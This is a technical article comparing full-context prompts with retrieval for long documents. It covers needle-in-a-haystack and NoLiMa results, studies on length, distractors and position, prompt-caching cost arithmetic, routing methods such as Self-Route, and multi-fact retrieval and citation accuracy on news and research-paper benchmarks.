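In the basic test, called "needle in a haystack", a tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text about something else, asks a question that only this sentence answers, then lengthens the text and asks again. The developer Greg Kamradt made the test popular in 2023. He hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco among essays by the investor Paul Graham, then asked models for the best thing to do in the city.

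Models soon got nearly perfect scores because most words of the question also occur in the needle, so a plain keyword search would have passed the test too. A language model draws on earlier text through attention, which weights each earlier token by how well it matches what the model is working on, and a repeated phrase is one of the easiest matches. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that a needle unrelated to its surroundings is easier to find, and that a single planted sentence can only provide simple evidence.

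Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed the words that the question and the needle shared. One needle reads "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", and the question is which character cannot eat Brandade, a dish of salted cod. To answer, the model has to know that Brandade contains fish and that vegans do not eat fish, and it has to connect both facts with the needle. An easier version of the question names a meal that is obviously fish, which saves one step. In another needle, a character says he is lactose intolerant, and the question is who cannot drink a cappuccino.

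The test guards against other shortcuts by using shuffled book excerpts as filler and placing the needle at many different depths. Each model also answers the questions with very little filler, so that errors from never having heard of Brandade are not attributed to input length.

Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models that accept at least 128,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens of filler, a quarter of that minimum, most models scored less than half of what they had on short inputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better than most, but its score still fell from 99% to 70%. The models did far better when the question shared words with the passage containing the answer, which suggests that the lack of shared words made the task hard.

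People who use a staff handbook often ask questions like those in NoLiMa. An employee might ask "I only do mornings, how much leave can I carry over?", which shares no words with the relevant rule, "Staff who work 60% of full-time hours get 60% of each limit". A search might miss that rule, but a full-context prompt at least contains it.

### When the model has already found the text

In NoLiMa, a wrong answer can mean that the model overlooked the needle or that it found the needle but drew no conclusion from it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out the first cause. They split short problems that models usually solve into evidence and question, then put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between.

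The four kinds of problem were adding up three variables from a list of 50, school maths, multiple-choice exam questions, and writing short programs. In a separate run, the team had models recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. With the input stretched to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, passed this check on 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, as well as it did without filler. But its accuracy in answering the same problems fell by 24.2%.

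In one example of such a failure from the paper, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. Without filler, the model answers 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it writes that x2 "also equals 100", then three lines later that it does not have the value of x2 and cannot solve the problem.

Du and colleagues then made the filler weaker and weaker. They replaced the essays with spaces, which carry almost no information. For the two small open models, they went on to mask the filler, which means that attention skips it entirely. The model then works from exactly the same words as in the short version, and the only difference is that the evidence and the question have position numbers thousands of tokens apart. (Masking requires access to a model's internals, so the team tested the commercial models with spaces only.)

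| Model and filler | Variable sums | School maths | Multiple choice | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, masked | 97.0 → 47.0 | 86.1 → 66.5 | 62.8 → 41.7 | 57.3 → 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B, masked | 66.0 → 32.0 | 64.5 → 49.4 | 53.8 → 42.0 | 34.8 → 26.9 |
| GPT-4o, spaces | 100 → 100 | 87.8 → 80.8 | 82.4 → 81.4 | 68.3 → 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0, spaces | 100 → 100 | 83.2 → 89.4 | 81.9 → 78.0 | 86.0 → 84.2 |

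Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it.

Du and colleagues conclude from this that longer inputs make answers worse even when the model finds the evidence well and has little to distract it. They add that tests that only measure whether a model finds the evidence will overstate what it can do with long documents. The second point seems right, and the x3 example illustrates it well. The first holds much better for the two small models than for the two large ones. Du and colleagues report drops between 13.9% and 85% in their abstract, but with spaces as filler neither GPT-4o nor Gemini lost that much on any task at any length, and Gemini got better at school maths.

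The masked test is also unrealistic. Real prompts don't have 30,000 masked tokens in the middle, and the models are very unlikely to have seen such a gap in training. Du and colleagues link the drop to the positions that models see during training. If that is the explanation, developers can reduce the effect by training on longer inputs.

The results for a third commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, are too unreliable to support any conclusion. Its multiple-choice score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%, which seems to contradict the findings above. But random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was probably refusing or answering in a form that the grader couldn't read. The paper also calls the model 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another, and prints identical numbers for two of the four tasks.

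The paper also tests a remedy in which the model first copies out the evidence it considers relevant, then answers from a fresh prompt containing only this copy and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the input, Mistral 7B solved 35.5% of the school maths problems when answering directly and 66.7% with this method. GPT-4o gained at most four percentage points on two standard tests with documents. In effect, the model does its own retrieval, with the whole text in view and no index. However, processing the whole input once still costs money, and the method fails if the model leaves needed evidence out of the copy.

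### Length, distractors and position

Lengthening a prompt also adds text that resembles the answer and moves the needed passage further from the beginning or the end. Any of these three changes could make a model's answers worse, and they call for different remedies.

The masked test gives the clearest evidence on length, because it leaves no other text to distract the model. Du and colleagues also ran a version with the evidence directly before the question and the spaces in front of both, so the distance between evidence and question stayed the same. Accuracy still fell, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral at 30,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues made a similar comparison with real text, keeping the needle at a fixed distance from the end while lengthening the text before it. Accuracy fell on the harder questions.

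Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, report the same tendency on deliberately simple tasks, including copying a series of repeated words. Performance fell as inputs grew, though unevenly. Copying a longer series also means writing a longer answer, so that task does not separate the effect of longer input from that of longer output. All three work for Chroma, a company that sells search databases and so has an interest in the finding.

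To study distractors, a tester has to keep the length fixed and change what the filler says. Modarressi and colleagues did this by adding a sentence that contains the question's key word but is useless for the answer. For the Brandade question, that could be a passing remark about a newspaper article on Brandade. The key word can then draw the model's attention to the wrong place, and accuracy fell further than with ordinary filler of the same length. In the handbook, the sick-leave rule is this kind of distractor.

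*More Documents, Same Length* (2025) instead varies the number of documents while keeping the total length and the position of the needed text constant. The questions required facts from several documents. As the number of documents rose, accuracy fell by up to 20% for most models but stayed level for Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. So 50 separate one-page policies may be harder for a model to use than one 50-page manual with the same number of tokens.

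The position effect is the best known of the three, because of *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and others. They gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which held the answer, and varied that document's position from front to back. They also gave models a long list of random identifiers and asked for the value next to one of them. The models did best when the needed item was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle. In the worst placements, GPT-3.5 did worse with the documents than without them. The paper led developers to put the best passages first or last, which is still common advice.

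Later results suggest that the effect of position is less consistent than it first appeared. In Modarressi and colleagues' tests, accuracy dipped when the needle was in the middle of the input on the easier questions. On the harder ones, with long inputs, accuracy was low at most depths, so moving the needle would not have helped much. Du and colleagues saw accuracy drop even with the evidence at the very start or the very end, the two places that *Lost in the Middle* recommends.

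Small details of layout can matter as much as position, at least in small models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the identifier task with Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. Its accuracy, averaged over all positions, fell from 81% to 10% when they replaced the hyphens in the identifiers with ampersands. A current commercial model probably wouldn't show such a large drop, but the result is a reminder that errors in a long prompt can have causes other than its length.

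### Where the effect remains in 2026

On some models and tasks, the effect has disappeared. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026), which adds citations to NoLiMa, tested inputs from 10,000 to a million characters, or roughly 240,000 tokens. Each score is based on 16 cases, with the needle at the start, a third of the way in, two thirds of the way in, or at the end. GPT-5 answered all the easier questions correctly at every length, so those scores show no effect of length or position. On the harder, Brandade kind, it got at least 14 of 16 right at every length.

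Gemini 3 Flash also answered all the easier questions correctly. It missed some of the harder ones, but no more at a million characters (13 of 16 right) than at 10,000 (11 of 16). On the harder questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 14 right at 10,000 characters to 8 at 700,000, and GLM-5.2, an open model from China, fell from 10 at 10,000 characters to 4 at a million. With 16 cases, a difference of one or two could be chance, but these drops are larger.

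The same team built a test in which the question repeats the wording of the needed facts and the filler consists of unrelated statements. On this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 98% at every length, and Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 93% up to 700,000 characters. Models of this class can reliably find a plainly worded fact in a long, unrelated text. The study did not include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, which may well have closed some of the remaining gap on the harder questions.

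Small open models, which many organisations run because they are cheap or because their data must stay in-house, can still lose much of their accuracy as inputs grow. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) proposes a repair and also reports scores for two such models without it. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The decline was much smaller on ordinary questions about a set of documents, where Qwen2.5-7B went from 86.4% at 4,000 tokens to 71.4% at 64,000. The repair, which adjusts how the model treats positions according to the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa scores to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, but the score still fell by about half between the two lengths.

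LLMLingua-2, one of the rival methods in that comparison, shortens a prompt by deleting words it classifies as dispensable, without using the question. At 4,000 tokens, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the document questions from 86.4% with the full text to 56.2%, and at 64,000 tokens from 71.4% to 46.6%. Removing unneeded text helps only if the method can identify that text, and the question is usually the best clue.

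Letting the model reason before it answers also helps. In *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that models with nearly perfect scores on the standard tests failed some basic lookups, and that enough written-out reasoning largely fixed these failures. This makes sense for the Brandade question, because a model that first writes "Brandade is made of fish, so look for a vegan" has produced the word "vegan", which appears in the hidden sentence but not in the question. Modarressi and colleagues had also found that reasoning helped, though in the models they tested it did not remove the decline at long lengths.

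### What a fixed template costs

The invented staff handbook is about 20,000 tokens, or some 80,000 characters. At 100,000 characters, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 16 of the easier NoLiMa questions correctly. On the harder ones, GPT-5 still made no mistakes, and the other two got 13 each. With Qwen3-4B, the same handbook could lead to very poor answers to any question that does not use the handbook's own words. The advice to keep prompts short is therefore useful only for some systems.

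The error formula turns this into a threshold. Write $e_{\text{short}}$ for the error rate when the retrieved text is sufficient, $e_{\text{insuff}}$ for the rate when it is not, and $e_{\text{full}}$ for the rate with the full-context prompt. Retrieval makes fewer errors only if the share of questions for which it delivers sufficient text is above

$$s^*=\frac{e_{\text{insuff}}-e_{\text{full}}}{e_{\text{insuff}}-e_{\text{short}}}$$

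With the earlier invented rates of 5%, 60% and 12%, this gives 0.48/0.55, or 87%, as in the first example. If the extra text barely affects the model and $e_{\text{full}}$ is 6%, the threshold rises to 98%, which few search systems reach. If the model is small and $e_{\text{full}}$ is 40%, the threshold drops to 36%, and retrieval produces fewer errors than the full-context prompt even with a mediocre search engine.

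None of the published tests can supply $e_{\text{full}}$ for a particular template, because their needles sit among novels, essays or spaces, whereas the unneeded text in a handbook is about the same subject as the question and contains many passages that almost answer it. That probably makes it more distracting than anything in NoLiMa's standard version. However, many employees use the handbook's own words, which makes their questions easier than the Brandade question.

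The harm from unneeded text is not hard to measure, though. Someone who knows the handbook writes a hundred or so realistic questions and marks the sections that each one needs. The model answers every question twice, once with only those sections in the prompt and once with the complete template, and the difference in errors is the harm done by the unneeded text. Some questions should avoid the handbook's vocabulary, and some should have a tempting wrong section nearby, as the carry-over question does. Because a fixed template contains the same unneeded text every time, its builders can also move a troublesome section or reword its heading and see at once whether that helps. They need to run the questions again whenever they change the model.

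## Three machine manuals: pasting in everything against retrieving a few passages

Comparing full documents with hand-picked sections measures the harm done by unneeded text. A working system must find the sections with a search engine, which can miss relevant passages. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared full documents with real search results on safety questions about workshop machines. Its result therefore reflects the harm from both unneeded text in the long prompt and missed passages in the short one.

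### A mill, a lathe and a robot

The machines were a hand-operated mill, a computer-controlled lathe and a robot arm that works beside people. An earlier project had produced 162 questions about them, with reference answers that manufacturing and safety experts had checked. Some answers come from one section of a manual, and others combine several. A worker might ask what happens if the robot takes 1,000 milliseconds to stop when its safety limit is 200. The answer depends on how the manual defines the limit, how the robot stops, and how its control system treats the two numbers.

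Hamilton and colleagues supplied text through either semantic search, which compares embeddings, keyword search, or a full-context prompt containing the text of all three manuals, always in the same order. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, answered every question with each method, giving 972 answers. A stronger model, GPT-5 Pro, judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the reference.

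| Text supplied | Mini correct | Nano correct | Both models | Input tokens per question | Cost per question | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three manuals | 75.9% | 70.4% | 73.1% | 247,754 | $0.118 | 2.8 s |
| Semantic search | 67.3% | 63.6% | 65.4% | 8,399 | $0.0045 | 4.0 s |
| Keyword search | 62.3% | 59.3% | 60.8% | 8,569 | $0.0046 | 3.6 s |

Because both methods faced the same questions, their results can be compared pair by pair. There are 324 pairs for the manuals and semantic search, one for each question and model. In 245 of them both answers were right or both were wrong, which says nothing about which method is better. In the other 79, the full-context answer alone was right 52 times and the semantic-search answer alone 27 times. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, with about 40 on each side. McNemar's test measures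 the distance from that even split:

$$\frac{(52-27)^2}{52+27}=7.9$$

Chance would produce a value this large about once in 200 tries (p = 0.0049). The evidence is a little weaker than that because every question appears twice, once per model, and a passage the search misses is missing for both. If the two models had always succeeded and failed together, there would be half as much evidence and p would be about 0.05.

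Pasting in the full manuals did not slow the models down, although it made the prompt about 30 times as long. Mean response times were 4.7 seconds with the full manuals and 5.4 seconds with semantic search, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Over the 324 pairs, pasting in the full manuals cost about $36.80 more than semantic search and produced 25 more correct answers, or about $1.47 per extra correct answer ($0.71 with nano and $2.08 with mini). That is a low price for learning how to stop a machine from starting while someone has a hand in it, but a high one for finding a part number. Moving from nano to mini while keeping semantic search cost only about $0.14 per extra correct answer, though that rests on a difference of six questions.

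### What counts as a wrong answer

Even with all three manuals in the prompt, the models got 27% of the answers wrong. Both methods failed in 60 of the 324 pairs. Some of these errors probably came from the test itself, because the prompt may have lacked information needed for the answers. The earlier project had also drawn on workplace safety regulations, but Hamilton and colleagues supplied only the manuals so that everything would fit in the context window. Manuals also put some facts in diagrams and warning labels, which text extraction loses.

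For some of these questions, the models correctly replied that the documents did not settle the matter, and the judge marked them wrong. Hamilton and colleagues note that this affects every method. It may not affect them equally, though. When a search misses the needed passage, the model is right to abstain given what it was shown, but the judge scores that the same as an invented stopping procedure. The 7.7-point gap is therefore a difference in correct answers, and the difference in hallucinations could be larger or smaller.

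A study from Montevideo shows how much this choice matters. Sastre, Moncecchi and Rosá (2026), in *Derivation Prompting*, put 135 real student questions to two Claude 3 models, which answered from 17 pages of a university website. Their judge gave each answer a score from 1 to 5, and they accepted anything from 3 up. A score of 3 means that the answer contains nothing false and nothing useful either. With the smaller model, retrieval produced more acceptable answers than the full pages did, 72.6% against 65.2%. But 27 of the full-context answers scored 4 or 5, compared with 24 of the retrieval answers. Counting only useful answers puts the full pages slightly ahead, while counting the absence of false statements puts retrieval ahead. (With the larger model, the two methods were nearly level on both counts.)

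Hamilton and colleagues graded only final answers, so it is unclear how many of the 52 wins for the full manuals came from passages that the search had missed. They also ran semantic and keyword search separately. Merging the two rankings might have recovered some of those passages. They tested only small models. A larger one might handle 248,000 tokens better, as the long-input tests suggest, but it might also answer better from incomplete passages, so the gap could widen or narrow.

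### Storing the manuals after the model has read them

A simpler problem with the $0.118 cost is that Hamilton and colleagues seem to have charged every token at full price for every question, even though the manuals never changed. The three manuals contain 247,754 tokens, which cost $0.186 at GPT-5.4 mini's normal price of $0.75 per million, and that is almost exactly the average cost they report for mini.

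Prompt caching is the reuse of stored calculations for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, called the prefix. For each token in the prefix, the provider stores a set of numbers known as key-value states. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt Caching 201*, caching happened automatically at the time for prompts of 1,024 tokens or more, with no extra fee. Caching may also explain why the long prompts were no slower.

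Cache-augmented generation applies the same idea on the operator's own computers. After each answer, the system in *Don't Do RAG* deletes only the states the question added, so the next user starts with just the documents' states. With 85,000 tokens of documents, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B took 92 seconds per question without stored states and 2.3 seconds with them.

The same paper compared answer quality on six test sets, with between 21,000 and 85,000 tokens of documents. Cached documents beat the best search setting on five of them, by small margins of 0.007 to 0.028 on BERTScore, which has a maximum of 1. Search won on the largest set of HotpotQA questions. BERTScore measures how close an answer's wording is in meaning to the reference answer, so a fluent answer with one wrong date could still score well. Search was faster than caching when it returned few passages. On the largest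 set, keyword search with three passages took 0.7 seconds in total, and embedding search with three took 1.3.

### When retrieval becomes cheaper again

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* page lists cached input at $0.075 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal price. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) gives the same ratio for the whole GPT-5 series, which includes nano. Once the manuals are cached, a question with all three in the prompt costs about $0.019 on mini and $0.005 on nano, including the answer. On average, this is 0.8 cents more per question than semantic search, down from 11.4 cents without caching, and each additional correct answer costs about ten cents instead of $1.47. Nano with all three manuals also becomes cheaper than mini with semantic search, at $0.005 against $0.007 a question, and it got five more questions right.

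Newer models have even larger discounts, but they also charge for filling the cache. The table shows the input cost of one question. Prices for the two GPT-6.2 models come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* list, and those for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna come from an earlier version of that list. The table leaves out the cost of output and of first filling the cache.

| Model | Manuals, normal price | Manuals, cached | 8,399 retrieved tokens |
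|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.186 | $0.019 | $0.0063 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.98 | $0.099 | $0.067 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.50 | $0.025 | $0.017 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.025 | $0.0025 | $0.0008 |

On Sol and Astra, cached tokens cost a twentieth of the normal price, so the manuals cost only about half as much again as the retrieved passages. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price to write a prefix to the cache for at least 30 minutes, and each reuse extends its life to at least 30 minutes from that moment. For 2.5 times the normal price, the prefix stays for at least 12 hours. If $F$ is the number of tokens in the fixed text, $p$ the normal price per token, $w$ and $r$ the multipliers for writing and reading, and $n$ the number of questions that one write serves, each question costs

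$$F\,p\,\frac{w+(n-1)\,r}{n}$$

Retrieval costs $Rp$ per question, where $R$ is the number of retrieved tokens. Setting the two equal gives the size of collection at which they break even:

$$F^*=\frac{nR}{w+(n-1)\,r}$$

Any larger collection is cheaper to search. With the 8,399 retrieved tokens of the manuals study, a write multiplier of 1.25 and a read multiplier of 0.05, the break-even sizes are:

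| Questions per cache write | Retrieval is cheaper above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 49,000 tokens |
| 100 | 135,000 tokens |
| 1,000 | 164,000 tokens |

With very heavy use, the limit approaches 168,000 tokens, 20 times the retrieved text. The three manuals exceed it, so semantic search stays cheaper however many questions arrive. The comparison is closer for the staff handbook from the earlier examples, because its search returned only 1,500 tokens. Sending all 20,000 of the handbook's tokens becomes cheaper once a single cache write serves more than 48 questions.

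A small workshop rarely produces that much traffic. Suppose its workers put 12 questions a day to GPT-6.2 Sol, one an hour. The 30-minute cache would expire before each question, so the firm would pay more than it would without caching. With the 12-hour cache, the manuals cost $1.51 a day, or about 12.6 cents a question, against about two cents for retrieval. If the manuals still gave 7.7 more correct answers per hundred on this model, which nobody has tested, each extra correct answer would cost about $1.38. That is nearly the price that Hamilton and colleagues' figures imply, despite the discount.

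These sums put retrieval at about two cents because they include the cost of searching, which the study leaves out. Hamilton and colleagues mention charges for embeddings and storage but consider them too small to matter. They are right about those two, since embedding all three manuals once costs half a cent at the $0.02 per million tokens that they quote. But OpenAI's hosted file search also costs $2.50 per 1,000 calls. That is a quarter of a cent per question, more than the $0.0019 that a semantic-search answer from nano cost in the study. On GPT-6 Luna, this fee raises the cost of retrieval to about $0.0033 a question, compared with $0.0025 for the cached manuals. Using the cached manuals then becomes cheaper overall after about 34 questions on one cache write, provided Luna accepts a prompt that long. A firm that runs its own index avoids the fee but needs someone to maintain it, and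 Hamilton and colleagues stress that small manufacturers often lack such staff.

Retrieval can also have a large upfront cost. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared sending a user's complete chat history of about 100,000 tokens with a system that first has a model extract short facts from it. The extraction cost 4.4 cents, more than sending the whole history once, and using the facts became cheaper only at around ten questions. The answers were also much less accurate. On one test, GPT-5-mini was right 82.4% of the time with the full history and 49.0% with the facts. In one conversation, a user who had gone to yoga twice a week later went three times, but the fact store still had the old number, so the model answered "twice", which matched the text it received.

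### Sending only the hard questions to the full text

Hamilton and colleagues suggest using retrieval for most questions and the full manuals only when retrieval seems inadequate. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Michigan had proposed such a method, Self-Route, in *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024). In their tests, retrieval and the full text produced identical answers to 63% of the questions, including some identical mistakes, so using the full text for those questions added cost without changing the answer.

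Self-Route first gives the model five retrieved passages, about 1,500 tokens in all, and tells it to write "unanswerable" if they do not contain the answer. If the model writes "unanswerable", the system asks again with the whole text; otherwise it accepts the answer. The table gives average scores over nine sets of questions. The scores partly measure overlap with a reference answer, so they are not simple percentages of correct answers.

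| Model | Full text | Retrieval only | Self-Route | Questions settled by retrieval | Tokens used, compared with full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 49.7 | 37.3 | 46.4 | 77% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 32.6 | 48.9 | 57% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.1 | 30.3 | 35.3 | 74% | 39% |

GPT-4o declined to answer from the passages more often than Gemini, so it used more tokens but scored no lower than with the full text. Self-Route depends on the model recognising when its passages are insufficient. In the handbook example, where embedding search missed the part-time rule, a careful model would notice that the carry-over rule covers only full-time staff, write "unanswerable", and receive the whole handbook. If that rule had not included the words "full-time", Self-Route would have accepted the wrong answer.

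The DeepMind and Michigan team also looked at the questions the model declined. Some needed several searches, each depending on the result of the last. Others were too general for a search, such as what a group thinks about a subject, or depended on something a story implies but doesn't state.

Later systems differ in when they decide. *Route Before Retrieve* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a model choose before any search, based on the question and the document's type, title, length and opening lines. When Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered questions on long documents, this method (Pre-Route) sent 29% of the questions to the full text and scored 3.47 out of 4. Self-Route sent 41% and scored 3.39. The full text alone scored 3.46 and retrieval alone 3.32. On a different benchmark of multiple-choice questions, with the same model reasoning before it answered, Pre-Route and Self-Route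 both got 50% correct, but Pre-Route used the full text less often. Because the router has not seen the passages, it cannot detect a failed search. It would probably class the carry-over question as a simple lookup.

Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in a different paper called *Beyond the Context Window*, decide while the answer is being written. Their router measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens in the first 30 tokens of the answer:

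$$H=-\frac{1}{30}\sum_{t=1}^{30}\sum_{w}P_t(w)\log P_t(w)$$

$P_t(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at step $t$. With natural logarithms, a 90–10 split between "three" and "five" contributes 0.33 to the inner sum, and an even split contributes 0.69. If the average exceeds 1.2, the system discards the answer and starts again with the full text. This happened for 18.2% of questions. On one benchmark, the system kept 97.4% of the full-text accuracy at 29% of the cost.

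Some of the gain from escalating comes from switching models, because Llama 4 Maverick answered from the retrieved passages while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro answered from the full text. The team also reports a correlation of 0.85 between $H$ and hallucination, but it measured this on questions that included misleading passages designed to make the model uncertain. Among the answers with the lowest $H$, 6% were still not grounded in the documents, and a router of this kind lets such answers through.

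The Self-Route and Pre-Route papers compare costs without the discount that caching gives for repeated text, and that discount changes the comparison. Suppose GPT-6.2 Sol receives 60 evenly spaced questions about the three manuals over ten hours, and a router includes the full text with every fifth one. The table gives the cost of input, including OpenAI's search fee wherever the system searches.

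| Method | Cost of 60 questions |
|---|---|
| Retrieval for every question | $1.16 |
| All manuals for every question, 30-minute cache | $2.08 |
| Router, 12-hour cache for the manuals | $2.67 |
| Router, no cache | $7.10 |

The router is the most expensive choice. Every question requires a search, and the few questions that go to the full manuals arrive 50 minutes apart, so a 30-minute cache expires between them. Answering every question from the full text costs less because the steady traffic keeps the cache alive. A router saves money mainly when the collection is much larger than the three manuals, or when there are too few questions to keep a cache alive and most of them need only retrieval.

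Hamilton and colleagues also propose the simpler method of finding out which machine the worker means and loading only that manual. If the manuals are about equally long, each has roughly 83,000 tokens. On Sol, a cached read of one manual then costs about $0.008, half as much as reading the 8,399 retrieved tokens. The worker can choose among the three machines by tapping a button, so no other search is needed. Each manual needs its own cache and enough questions to keep that cache from expiring, and a question that compares two machines would need both manuals.

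## Questions that need several facts at once: news articles and research papers

Some questions about the workshop machines needed several sections of a manual. If a search returned only one section, the model had to guess or abstain. Banerjee and colleagues tested questions that need several facts, and scored the search, the answers and the citations separately.

### A right answer with the right lines

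In these tests, every line of text in the prompt has a number, and the model must return its answer with the numbers of all the lines it relied on. A program checks whether the answer is right and whether the citations include every line that the team marked as evidence. The strictest score, answer-and-evidence accuracy, counts only questions that pass both checks.

One example places two statements in a long list of unrelated ones. Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand (line 56), and the company is based in Mumbai (line 67). The question is which smart wearable came from a company based in Mumbai. A model that answers "FitBand" and cites only line 56 gives the right answer, but it may have just named the only smart wearable it noticed.

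The strict score can also be unfair, because several newspapers often cover the same event and a model fails if it cites an article the team did not mark, however well that article supports the answer.

### Finding one fact and finding them all

The news test uses MultiHop-RAG, a public set of 609 articles with questions that need two to four facts, each from a different article. *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (Garg and Andreopoulos, 2026) gives an example from the same news collection, a question about who in the cryptocurrency industry faces trial for fraud and conspiracy and, according to prosecutors, committed the fraud for personal gain. The answer is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX.

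Banerjee and colleagues cut the articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens, ranked the chunks by embedding similarity to each of the 2,255 answerable questions, and checked how far down the ranking the needed facts were. Any-fact coverage is the share of questions for which the search finds at least one needed fact, and all-facts coverage is the share for which it finds all of them.

| Chunks returned | Any-fact coverage | All-facts coverage |
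|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 10 | 82% | 19% |
| 50 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 71% |

Most of the gap between 82% and 19% is simple arithmetic. Suppose a question needs $n$ facts and the search finds each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. It finds some fact with probability $1-(1-p)^n$ and all of them with probability $p^n$. Eliminating $p$ gives

$$\text{all}=\left(1-(1-\text{any})^{1/n}\right)^{n}$$

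If any-fact coverage is 82% and a question needs two facts, the chance of missing a given fact is the square root of 0.18, or 0.42. The chance of finding it is therefore 0.58, and the chance of finding both is 0.58², or 33%. At the same coverage, the chance of finding every needed fact is 8% for three facts and 1.5% for four.

In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Ammann, Golde and Akbik (2025) counted the facts that the real questions in this collection need: two for 42.2% of them, three for 30.4%, and four or more for 15.6%. The rest have no answer. Weighting the three results by these shares gives 19%, exactly what Banerjee and colleagues measured. The exact match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes the same 82% for every kind of question. If every fact instead has the same chance of being retrieved, the result is 17% and the chance per fact is about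 one half. This is close to what was found in a sample of 50 questions, where the top ten chunks contained 49.6% of the needed facts.

A search that finds each fact half the time will score well on any-fact coverage, because it often finds at least one of the facts a question needs, but it will rarely find all of them. To find all the evidence for 90% of three-fact questions, it would have to find each fact about 96.5% of the time. Any-fact coverage is nevertheless a common measure, and Ammann and colleagues use it.

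### What the models answered

Banerjee and colleagues then gave three models the retrieved chunks and had them answer the 50 sampled questions with citations. In a second condition, the prompt contained every article with a needed fact plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in total. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last row shows all-facts coverage for the same 50 questions, which were somewhat easier to search for than the full set.

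| | 10 chunks | 50 chunks | 200 chunks | Source articles plus 20 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 72 | 76 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 70 | 74 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| Every needed fact in the prompt | 28 | 58 | 90 | 100 |

With ten retrieved chunks, the models score 26 to 34 points lower than with the other prompt, but the comparison is unfair. Retrieval had to search all 609 articles, while the other prompt was built to include the two to four that mattered, so the hardest part of the search was already done. A full-context prompt was not possible, because the whole collection comes to 1.2 million tokens, more than any of the three models could read at once. A fair test would have retrieval search the same two dozen articles, which Banerjee and colleagues leave to future work.

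With 200 chunks, the retrieved text is nearly as long as the articles and contains every needed fact for 90% of the questions, yet the models still score 8 to 12 points lower than they do with the articles. This gap is only four to six questions out of 50, so chance could explain part of it. The wording of the prompt also matters. When the team asked for the answer alone, without citations, Sonnet 4.5 got 68% right both with 200 chunks and with the articles.

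GPT-5 got 30 of the 50 questions right with ten chunks, although every needed fact was present for only 14. It therefore answered at least 16 correctly without all the evidence. Sometimes one article is enough, since a single report of the trial could name Bankman-Fried. The model may also guess correctly which of two events came first, or remember the news from training. All-facts coverage therefore limits how many answers the retrieved text can fully support, not how many the model gets right. Even that limit holds only if every marked fact is necessary and the team marked all the evidence.

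The citations were much worse than the answers. With the source articles in the prompt, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered 28% of the questions correctly with complete citations, and Sonnet 4.5 did so for 8%. Banerjee and colleagues found that the models often answered correctly but cited only one of the needed facts, so a reader who checks the citations will find support for only part of the answer.

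The team repeated the test with 200 questions and three open models. GLM-5.2 got 88.5% right with the source articles and 52.5% with ten chunks. The gaps were smaller for the weaker models, GPT-OSS-120B (54% against 41.5%) and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (48.2% against 28.5%). Both weaker models got about 75% right with the articles when they did not have to cite.

### Eleven research papers

A second test does compare the two methods on the same documents. It uses QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing papers, for which experts marked the paragraphs that contain the answers. For each question, Banerjee and colleagues combined the right paper with ten others from the set. The model received either all eleven papers or the three paragraphs that ranked highest in a search of them.

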